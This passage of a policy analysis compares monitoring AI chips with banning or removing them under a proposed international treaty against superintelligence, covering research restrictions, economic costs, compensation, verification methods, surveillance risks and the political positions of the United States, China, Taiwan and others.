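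The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

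AI was mainly helping human researchers at that point. According to Globaia's summary, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. METR (2026) also tested AI agents on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. It estimated in July that humans gave better value than the agents once the budget passed a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

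Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic already has. OpenAI shows signs of a change too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

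If AI assistance doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. The number of chips needed in the example would then fall from 100,000 to 10,000 in about one year instead of two. METR measured the overall improvement of models, so its results don't directly show how fast algorithms are improving. But Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

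This weakens an assumption behind the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer, so the treaty could focus on training and let people keep using existing models. By late 2026, that was much harder to assume about the best models.

### Controlling inference under each route

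Under monitoring, inspectors could control inference either by looking for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or improving AI, or by checking that chips run only approved models. The second method is simpler and more private because inspectors don't have to read users' requests. But it works only if the approved models are harmless no matter what users ask them to do.

If the permitted models could do AI research, inspectors would have to examine the work those models were doing. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting the training of a new model. A request to improve a program, for example, could be ordinary engineering or a step towards more efficient training. Companies already screen their services for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough that screening is.

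A prohibition avoids most of this checking and sharply limits how many copies of a model can run. If each copy needs 16 H100s, a site with 100,000 H100s could run 6,250 copies, while a hidden cluster of 16 could run one. AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas, so removing chips would slow their research by limiting both the number of copies and the experiments they can run. A production moratorium would leave roughly 20 million chips in place, enough for more than a million copies, and monitors would still have to check how those chips are used.

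Neither monitoring nor banning chips offers much protection if a single copy of a model can do the harm. Someone with an open-weight model and a few hidden chips could ask it for help with a weapon, whatever happened to the large data centres. A ban would make those chips harder to get and replace, but smaller models might run on a gaming computer. Barnett therefore argues that governments should act before such a model exists.

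### Restricting research as well

Governments could also try to stop the methods from improving. If they slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. The fall to about 400 would take more than 13 years instead of five.

Limits on chips might themselves slow some of the progress that lets developers train AI with fewer chips. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this progress could slow substantially without larger training runs, because developers need such runs both to discover the best methods and to benefit from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test.

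But many useful algorithmic advances need little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 advances used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s without registering them, so it could block some major advances while smaller ones continue steadily.

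Scher and colleagues also worry that the number of chips needed could fall suddenly. The transformer alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have little warning of another such discovery. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

Their draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, enables distributed training outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips and their manufacture. A technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

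To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

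The rules would restrict what people may publish and teach, which raises a free speech objection. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. Whether this is constitutional is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

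Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. The United States treated it as a military technology and restricted its export until 1996, but the program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. In 1996, a federal judge ruled that computer code counted as protected speech. AI research has many more civilian uses than bomb design, so courts might treat it more like encryption.

Supporters reply that the restrictions would be narrow and that the danger justifies them. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

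Even a lawful ban might be hard to enforce, because people can work on algorithms privately and much of the knowledge is already public. The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that most scientists would obey the law, and that those who did not would lose funding, colleagues and the chance to publish. It also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Such measures could slow progress considerably without stopping every researcher.

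Drawing the line between permitted and prohibited work would be difficult. In Patel and Han's experiments, cleaning and selecting data improved efficiency more than redesigning models did. A rule that covered only algorithms would miss this data work, while one that covered all work on data would affect search engines, medical databases and many other products.

Secret government programmes would be harder to check than companies, because a state might not let foreign inspectors interview its military scientists. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviews with human researchers will reveal much less. Inspectors would then have to check the inference running at every data centre for prohibited research.

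## What each route costs and who pays

Monitoring costs money to run and exposes secrets. Removing chips needs less supervision in the long run, but it takes away services that people use every day and hardware that companies have already paid for.

The costs are easier to compare across four policies. In the first, inspectors monitor data centres while owners continue to run existing models. The second is a moratorium on chip production with no other controls. In the third, owners power off every AI chip but keep the hardware. In the fourth, governments remove the chips and dismantle the factories that make them.

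Nobody appears to have published a full cost estimate for any of the four. The dollar figures in the table are rough calculations from 2025 and 2026 data.

| | Monitoring, inference allowed | Production moratorium alone | All AI chips powered off | Chips and factories removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost services | Larger and newer models | Growth at first, then existing services as chips fail | Everything that needs AI chips | The same, probably for many years |
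| Stranded investment | Some clusters built for training | Half-built data centres and specialised chip plants | About $600 billion of chips, plus their buildings | The same, plus several hundred billion dollars of factories |
| Lost chip revenue | Depends on any production cap | Over $400 billion a year | Over $400 billion a year | The same, plus sales of other advanced chips |
| Inspection | Perhaps $13–25 billion a year | Low if whole factories close | Moderate: counting chips and searching for hidden ones | High during removal, then mostly searches |
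| Other electronics | Little effect | Cheaper memory, or a phone shortage if the halt covers all advanced chips | Little effect, unless gaming cards count | Severe shortages of phones and computers |
| Compensation to owners | Small | Chipmakers may claim, but chip owners gain | Owners may claim for lost use | Up to about $600 billion for chips, plus the factories |

### Chip sales, spending and commitments

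Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that, or $430 billion a year at the same pace. A moratorium would end most of these sales, along with those of other chip designers.

The economy as a whole would lose less than Nvidia would. Customers could spend their money on something else, and the engineers and materials would become available for other work. Nvidia's shareholders, who include many pension funds, would lose most of the company's operating profit, which was $77.5 billion in the quarter. Adding Nvidia's sales to its customers' spending on its chips would count the same money twice.

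The customers are mostly very large companies. The biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, and smaller AI clouds, manufacturers and other businesses for the remaining $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

Nvidia's supply commitments, which are promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity in future, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to the same summary. Nvidia has not yet paid this money, and if production stopped, it might never spend much of it. But suppliers that had expanded to fill its orders would have factories they could not use.

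Many of those suppliers are in Taiwan and South Korea. More than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. The United States and China would lead most of the proposed agreements, but Taiwan and South Korea, which have much smaller economies, would bear a large share of the cost of a moratorium.

Governments have closed a profitable industry by treaty before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty, Scher (2025) puts the CFC market at about $10 billion and compares it with Nvidia's stock market value, then $4 trillion. Comparing sales is fairer and makes the gap smaller, but Nvidia's data-centre business still takes in $10 billion about every nine days.

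### What users and owners would lose

Monitoring would preserve existing services, at least at first. OpenAI counted about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and the draft treaty would let them keep using it. Without large training runs to produce replacements, existing models would gradually become outdated, although they could still retrieve recent information online. Owners could switch many training clusters to inference, so monitoring would leave less hardware unused than the other policies.

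A production moratorium would also leave today's services running, but the supply of chips would stop growing and then shrink. Prices would probably rise. Companies that already owned chips would benefit because their hardware would become more valuable. Users would pay more, and new companies and poorer countries would find it hard to get any chips. Developers with half-built data centres would have buildings and power connections but no chips to install.

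Powering off every AI chip would end the services at once. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. That implies a total value of roughly $10 billion, most of which the owner would lose if the shutdown became permanent. A year's shutdown could cost more than a year's delay, because the owner would already have bought chips that were losing value. But those chips would lose value more slowly if every competitor's chips were also off and nobody could make better ones.

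Replacing 30 modern fabs at $10 billion to $20 billion each would cost $300 billion to $600 billion. Removing them would also affect people who never use AI, because the most advanced fabs make processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips. Apple, which relies on TSMC for the iPhone's main chips, sold about $210 billion worth of iPhones in its 2025 financial year. Older phones and computers would keep working for years, but replacements would be slower or unavailable.

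Governments could avoid much of this harm by dismantling only the equipment for high-bandwidth memory and AI packaging. That might even help other buyers, since high-bandwidth memory takes up factory space that could be used to make ordinary memory. But the breakout time would be shorter, because the hardest part of the industry to rebuild would still be there.

### Compensation

Replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion at that year's price of about $31,000 per H100. Using newer chips would lower the total because they give more computing power for the money, but including chips sold in 2026 would raise it.

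If governments paid that price, most of the money would go to some of the world's richest companies. The five biggest owners, with 71 per cent of this computing power, would receive about $440 billion. Governments could spend less by offering lower prices for older chips, but owners would then have more reason to hide them.

Governments might not have to compensate chip owners for every loss. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but the Supreme Court has distinguished taking property from restricting its use. It ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed a brewer nothing after banning alcohol, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government had to pay for raisins it took from growers. Owners would probably have a stronger claim if officials took their chips than if a law required them to switch the chips off.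 Courts might also treat chips that endangered the public as contraband, which would weaken any claim.

More recently, Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, and after years of litigation it agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. A buyout of AI chips could cost hundreds of times as much.

Compensating owners for stranded chips shifts the loss to taxpayers without reducing it, so adding the compensation to the value of the chips would count the same loss twice. Under a moratorium, governments could tax the owners of existing chips on their gains and use the money to compensate chipmakers and their workers.

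### What verification would cost

The published cost estimates cover only small parts of the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate for checking chips' locations by timing their replies to trusted servers. Developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimate assumes the chips can already prove their identity, and it doesn't cover tracking them before they are installed.

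The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the American government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for ten extra staff at an average of $240,000 a year each. It estimates that the bill's new mandate would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. However, the bill concerns American exports and would not require officials to inspect every data centre in the United States and China.

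Even this narrower task is straining the resources of the agency that enforces export controls. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect this to be too little. They regard on-site inspections as effective but too expensive for routine use. One cheaper method is to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. Inspectors would not have to travel, though the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

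Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost to verify chip use across a whole treaty. The closest figure is a target from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which is for the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For $625 billion of chips, that would be between $6 billion and $63 billion, or roughly $1 billion to $13 billion a year over five years.

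Staff would cost more than equipment at the lower end of that range. Suppose a treaty covered 1,000 sites and each needed 50 inspectors, guards and technicians for round-the-clock cover. At $240,000 each, they would cost $12 billion a year, and the total with equipment would be about $13 billion to $25 billion. This is only an illustration, and a generous one compared with nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, but its inspectors mostly visit sites instead of living at them.

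Automation could reduce the number of people needed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable automatic checks to lower running costs and let more permitted work continue. Re-running samples of work also makes up a smaller share of costs at larger sites, because the number of checks does not depend on a site's size. Recomputing ordinary answers to users takes little computing power, but repeating part of a large training run could require the whole data centre, according to *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay explaining Cankaya's design.

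The cost of monitoring may also determine how long an agreement lasts. In the main example in Gan's model, monitoring remains worthwhile for both countries for almost 19 months of a pause. Halving its cost extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means both would never agree at the same time. Gan's costs are not in dollars, so they are not directly comparable with the figures above. They also count only resources, not any harm to a country's security from revealing its secrets.

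### Trade and military secrets

An AI company's parameters and code may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival could copy them in hours. Its data centres also hold customers' conversations and sometimes government work. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also list the loss of the American lead in AI as a drawback of their plan, though that loss would appeal to China.

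Designs based on hashes and confidential re-runs would limit what inspectors learn. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. A Lawfare article makes a similar case for cryptographic methods that let one country prove a result to another without revealing the data behind it.

In principle, these designs answer much of the secrecy objection, but governments would have to trust equipment that nobody has yet tested against a hostile state. Until the equipment was ready, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. It could also create new weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that required location features could make American chips, and the systems that depend on them, easier to attack.

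Both of the stricter policies would expose fewer computing secrets, because chips that are switched off do no work for inspectors to see. But inspectors looking for hidden chips might still ask to enter military bases, and inspectors in a working fab would see manufacturing methods that TSMC and its customers guard closely. A moratorium that closed whole factories would expose the least, because satellites could do much of the checking.

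### Surveillance and control over computing

Monitoring would give governments new powers over the people who use and study AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the parts of their plan that gather AI chips into a few places, monitor training and track researchers. Officials who decide which chips may run could cut off a university, a newspaper or an opposition party and justify this as a safety measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification without proper limits could centralise information and power, and hold back innovation.

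Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous to freedom than the treaty. They expect a private company to build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control it and gain economic and military power that nobody else could challenge. Many of the treaty's powers would not be new, since governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict exports and carry out extensive surveillance.

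This is a good reply to someone who wants no agreement. It is a weaker argument for monitoring over removal, because removing the chips would also prevent superintelligence and would leave no large computing system for a government to take over. Existing AI can help a police state read messages and identify faces. Monitoring aimed at training would let that continue, while removal would make it much harder on a large scale.

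Removal would require coercion too. Officials would have to search buildings, seize property and punish people who kept chips. If better training methods made home computers dangerous, either route could lead to surveillance of private homes. But monitoring needs a permanent authority over computing that people depend on, while the authority created by a ban would have little left to control once it had removed the chips.

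Scher and colleagues suggest reducing the danger with narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. International approval would make it harder for the United States to switch off Chinese chips on a pretext. It would do little to protect citizens if their own government misused the information it collected about them. They would need independent courts at home.

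### Medicine, science and AI safety research

Some useful research needs little computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, trained for about 11 days on 64 of Google's older AI chips. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the draft treaty would not have required permission. Training ESM3, a newer protein model, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would have needed an exemption.

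*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects a moratorium to allow specialised AI for biology and medicine. Monitoring makes this straightforward, because officials can approve particular jobs. If every chip is off or gone, the exempt laboratories must get some back, and inspectors must then monitor those chips. Scientists who use the same chips for weather forecasts or physics simulations would need exemptions too.

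A ban on large-scale AI training could lead to deaths by delaying new medical treatments. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If AI would have led to a treatment that prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly 100,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether a particular ban would delay such a treatment, but a comparison that counts only company profits leaves out this possibility.

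AI safety researchers need chips and capable models to test their ideas. Most proposals would keep restrictions in place until researchers know how to build advanced AI safely, so a complete ban could prolong itself by slowing their work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and extinction risk, cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI safety in 2022. With ten H100s each, they would have needed only 4,000 chips, which governments could keep at one jointly guarded site. In Gan's model, the agreement remains worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries carry out verified safety research.

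### When monitoring is worth the risk

A simple rule can bring these costs together. Let *V* be the yearly value that monitoring preserves and removal would destroy, and *C* the yearly cost of running it. Monitoring also adds *p* to the yearly probability of failure, compared with removal, and a failure causes a loss of *L*. Monitoring is preferable when:

*V* − *C* > *p* × *L*

Suppose monitoring preserves $1 trillion a year and a failure would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of world economic output. Leaving out the running cost, the break-even point is an added risk of 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, a year. Monitoring would be better than removal only if it added less risk than that.

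These numbers are illustrative. The $1 trillion is plausible because Nvidia's customers are buying its data-centre products at a rate of $430 billion a year and must also pay for buildings, electricity and staff. But companies are spending based on what they hope AI will be worth, and they may be wrong.

Inspection costs have little effect on the break-even point. Subtracting $25 billion a year lowers it to 0.0975 points, and subtracting $100 billion lowers it to 0.09. The answer depends far more on how dangerous superintelligence is and how reliably inspectors can prevent it.

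People who disagree about the danger can use the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. In the table, *p* is the added yearly chance that somebody evades monitoring and builds a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

| Chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe | Expected yearly loss if monitoring adds a 0.1% chance that somebody builds it | Expected yearly loss if monitoring adds a 1% chance |
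|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 15% | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 50% | $500 billion | $5 trillion |

With $1 trillion at stake, somebody who puts the danger at 1 per cent would choose monitoring in both columns. Somebody who puts it at 50 per cent would accept monitoring by very reliable inspectors but not by fairly reliable ones. The 15 per cent row uses the risk from racing that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes in a model of when governments would choose a moratorium. The 38 per cent of respondents in the 2023 survey who put the danger at 10 per cent or more would be at or above the break-even point in the right-hand column.

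The size of the loss is just as disputed. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million puts the loss at $8,000 trillion and lowers the break-even point to about 0.0125 percentage points a year. Counting future generations would lower it much further. Some people reject the calculation because they think no amount of money can justify a risk of extinction. Fairness is also an issue, since people who use little AI would share the risk but receive few of the benefits.

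*The Economics of p(doom)* considers the related question of whether to build transformative AI at all. It finds that even if the AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, building it would be worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent. The limit is 1.2 per cent if the danger is instead that the AI cannot be corrected and causes extinction 50 years later. These limits apply to a single decision, whereas the risk from monitoring accumulates. At 0.1 percentage points a year, it would reach about 1 per cent after ten years.

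The risk from monitoring would also change over time. If it started at 0.03 percentage points a year and tripled annually, in line with the historical fall in the computing power needed to reach a given ability, it would pass the 0.1-point limit after about 13 months. Governments would then have to improve their inspections, restrict research or start removing chips.

A policy can also add risk when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. If the developer pauses at the start of a period of rapid AI progress, the pause removes about seven times as much risk as it adds. If it waits until about 13 months into that period, the pause starts to add more risk than it removes. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an agreement could make progress very fast once the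 agreement ended. Powered-off chips carry this danger because owners could restart them all at once, while removing the chips largely avoids it.

Removal could also fail, and *p* is the difference between the two probabilities. If a ban led many more owners to hide their chips, or gave one secret project an overwhelming advantage, removal might be the riskier choice. Then *p* would be negative, and monitoring would be better as long as the value it preserved exceeded its running cost.

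## Political feasibility and plans that combine the routes

Neither route would work in one country alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but ignored everyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement therefore needs both countries, the few places that make advanced chips, and enough other states that developers cannot escape it by moving abroad.

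### What each government would have to accept

A ban is simpler to check than monitoring, but it asks governments to give up more.

| | Monitoring, with existing chips in use | Removing chips and factories |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chinese inspectors in its data centres, and the loss of its lead in AI | Loss of its lead, most of Nvidia's business and everyday AI services |
| China | American inspectors in its data centres, and limits on research into better chips | Loss of AI services and of a chip industry it has spent years building |
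| Taiwan | Inspectors in TSMC's factories | Loss of its most important industry |
| Netherlands | American and Chinese control over ASML's sales | Loss of the market for ASML's best machines |
| States without an AI industry | Inspections and limits on research | Loss of AI services from abroad |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give China an equal vote with the United States and stop American companies from pulling ahead. But it would restrict research into better AI chips, and China could buy chipmaking equipment only with American consent. China's chip industry might therefore stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

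Under the consent rule, ASML would need American approval to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese factory and Chinese approval to sell one to an American factory. The Dutch government would therefore share control of its most important technology export with the United States and China.

Taiwan is in a harder position because it probably could not sign the treaty, and under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to anyone outside it. A separate arrangement, like the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites, would have to give TSMC the same trading rights as companies in member states. Many people in Taiwan also regard TSMC as a "silicon shield", because other countries have a strong reason to defend the island that makes their chips. Dismantling its factories would weaken that reason. Taiwan might ask for a security guarantee in return, which China would oppose.

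As a concession to armies and intelligence agencies, the draft would let inspectors rely more on automatic checks at sensitive sites and visit them less often. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might consider this unfair.

States without AI industries would give up the least, but MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because the cost of monitoring would be large relative to their economies. Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget, which would reduce this burden. But small states would have little influence, because the council could amend the treaty on its own and other countries could only recommend changes.

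### Permitted chips as a reward for joining

Monitoring lets governments offer access to AI chips in return for joining a treaty. Under the draft treaty, only members may own or make AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Similarly, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear technology.

MIRI's plan would also give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer ones would pay a share of their costs. States that stayed out would face bans on the AI services they export and, if necessary, sanctions.

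The offer may not attract a country with no AI industry if that country can rent chips over the internet or pay for a chatbot hosted elsewhere instead of owning chips. The draft doesn't prevent this, although Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off remote access. That would make membership more valuable but also deprive people in poor countries of services they already use.

If governments removed all the chips, they would have no computing power to share. They could still offer money or trade, but the main reason to join would be safety. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this would be enough, because a government that understood the danger would have no reason to build superintelligence and kill its own people. The essay adds that a coalition of major powers could deter a leader who disagreed,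 with military force if necessary.

This argument depends on leaders being almost certain of disaster. The essay concedes that some state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Some people already in the race see much worse odds. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Unless leaders become much more pessimistic than that, many will want to be offered a reward as well as warned of the danger.

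### How the main plans differ

The best-known plans differ in the limits they set and in who would enforce them. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Barnett and colleagues describe it as a layered defence that combines licences based on computing power with bans on dangerous abilities, such as self-improvement. Miotti's earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a simpler ban on training that uses more than a fixed amount of computation.

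Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets his limits much higher in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks.) He would cap both the total computation that goes into a model and how fast the model runs, and would enforce the caps mainly through the chips themselves.

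*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button". It would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide register of chip production, identity checks on large cloud customers, and production quotas like those the United States sets for controlled drugs.

| Plan | What it bans | What it monitors | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
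| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Declared data centres, chip production and researchers | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, permission above 10²² |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and certain dangerous abilities | Licensed developers | Licences tied to computing power |
| Miotti, 2023 | Developing, owning or using AI above the limit | Large stocks of chips | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ |
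| Keep the Future Human | Training or running AI above the limits | Computation, through company reports and the chips | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a limit | Chips, components and cloud customers | 10²⁵ FLOP as an example |
| Production moratorium | Making new advanced chips | Chip factories | None for training |

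Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft treaty. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for training to a third each year, that gap equals about six years of progress. GPT-6 Astra falls just under his limit, so companies would have to stop growing their training runs but could keep their current models.

His counting rules might change that result. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* count the computation used to prepare a model's training data, including the computation used to train any earlier AI that wrote some of that data. A company that trains each model partly on its predecessors' output would therefore reach the limit sooner.

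Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second equals the combined peak 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s. It would apply to each AI system, so it would slow down one very powerful system but wouldn't stop a company from running many smaller ones at once.

Miotti's 2023 treaty has the same training limit as the draft by Scher and colleagues but would be much more disruptive, because it would also ban owning or using a model trained above the limit. Today's leading AI services would have to close. The treaty's definition of a FLOP also needs updating, since it mentions only 32-bit operations and developers now train mostly with 16 bits or fewer.

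A loose limit restricts companies less, but it also protects less if dangerous AI turns out to need less computation than today's largest models. Aguirre therefore relies on other rules, such as licences and legal liability, to control dangerous systems below his limits.

### Stopping production while monitoring existing chips

Governments could halt chip production and monitor the chips that already exist. People would keep their AI services, and the number of chips to monitor would stop growing. If sales instead kept rising 2.5-fold a year from about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, cumulative sales would exceed 300 million by the end of 2028, about 16 times the total at the end of 2025.

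The halt would also stop the stock of chips from growing and so shortening the time governments have to respond to cheating. If monitoring failed at one site, inspectors could order it to shut down without worrying that new chips would soon replace its chips elsewhere.

China has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze. Epoch AI attributed 71 per cent of the computing power it had counted at the end of 2025 to five American companies, and only about 6 per cent to Chinese buyers. China's true share is probably higher because some owners are unknown and some chips were smuggled, but a freeze would still leave it far behind the United States.

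The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set similar limits on battleships, holding the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower limit, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. To keep China from leaving a chip moratorium for the same reason, the United States might have to switch off many of its own chips, which American companies would fight, or let China make more, which would break the moratorium.

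Taiwan and South Korea could also block the plan, because they would lose chip sales while American owners of existing chips gained. If a tax on those owners paid for compensation, the US Congress would have to agree to send much of the money abroad.

### Switching chips off until inspectors can check them

A more cautious combination extends the draft treaty's rule for unverified clusters to every AI chip. All of them would start switched off, and owners would restart them as inspectors became able to check how the chips were being used. Barnett and colleagues describe a version called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments act only after AI has caused serious harm, starting with an emergency shutdown and then building a worldwide monitoring system.

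This approach doesn't initially depend on unproven technology, and it would give companies a reason to pay for better verification. Data centres with slow links between small groups of chips could probably resume operating first, while sites that needed new security hardware might wait several years.

Public support could collapse before then, because people would lose their AI services on the first day. Governments would face pressure to approve sites before the inspectors were ready. The plan is therefore more realistic after a disaster, when people are frightened, than as a precaution.

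The United States and China could also delay each other's approvals. To prevent this, they might restart equal amounts of computing power at a time, so that a delay would hurt both. But on Epoch AI's figures, all the chips it attributes to Chinese buyers would be running again when the five American companies had restarted less than a tenth of theirs. Restarting equal percentages would suit the United States better but preserve its lead. The two governments would have to agree on a method before switching off any chips.

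### Allowing only new chips with secure controls

Governments could instead replace today's chips with ones that enforce the rules through built-in mechanisms such as licences and signed records. If several governments had to approve each licence, they could stop renewing the licences of a country that left the agreement.

This would require fewer inspectors once it was running, and owners could choose more freely where to keep their chips. Aguirre thinks regulators would need only reports on how the hardware is running, not direct access to customers' data or the models.

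Scher and colleagues expect secure controls to need another two to five years of development, and they cite an estimate of about four years before new chips could include them. If existing chips failed at 9 per cent a year, 69 per cent would still work after four years. Governments would have to monitor, switch off or buy back those chips in the meantime. Adding controls to existing chips might take only one or two years, but it would require locating the chips first.

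Aguirre is more optimistic and thinks current chips already have the features an early version needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues also think firmware updates could deliver a basic licensing system within a year, although a well-funded attacker might break it or forge licences. An early version might therefore control companies that want to obey the law but would be weak against a government that wants to cheat.

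Al Ramiah and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on connections between chips. They doubt that such limits will remain useful for long, because newer training methods exchange much less data.

Even with good security, each government would have to depend on chips that a rival could disable, and Nvidia and Huawei would resist showing their designs to foreign inspectors.

### Building up to an agreement

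Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path for governments that are not ready for these measures. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar systems. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year and warn each other of very large training runs. Inspectors could test their methods at a few sites before any limits took effect.

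Aguirre proposes that the United States act first. The American government would ask companies to stop training above his limit and tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. This could show that the United States was serious, but the pause would have to be short to preserve the American lead.

A gradual path is easier to begin but gives companies time to buy many more chips and train more capable models. Some early steps would help under either route, such as recording where chips go and asking governments not to build secret data centres.

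### Where politics stood in December 2026

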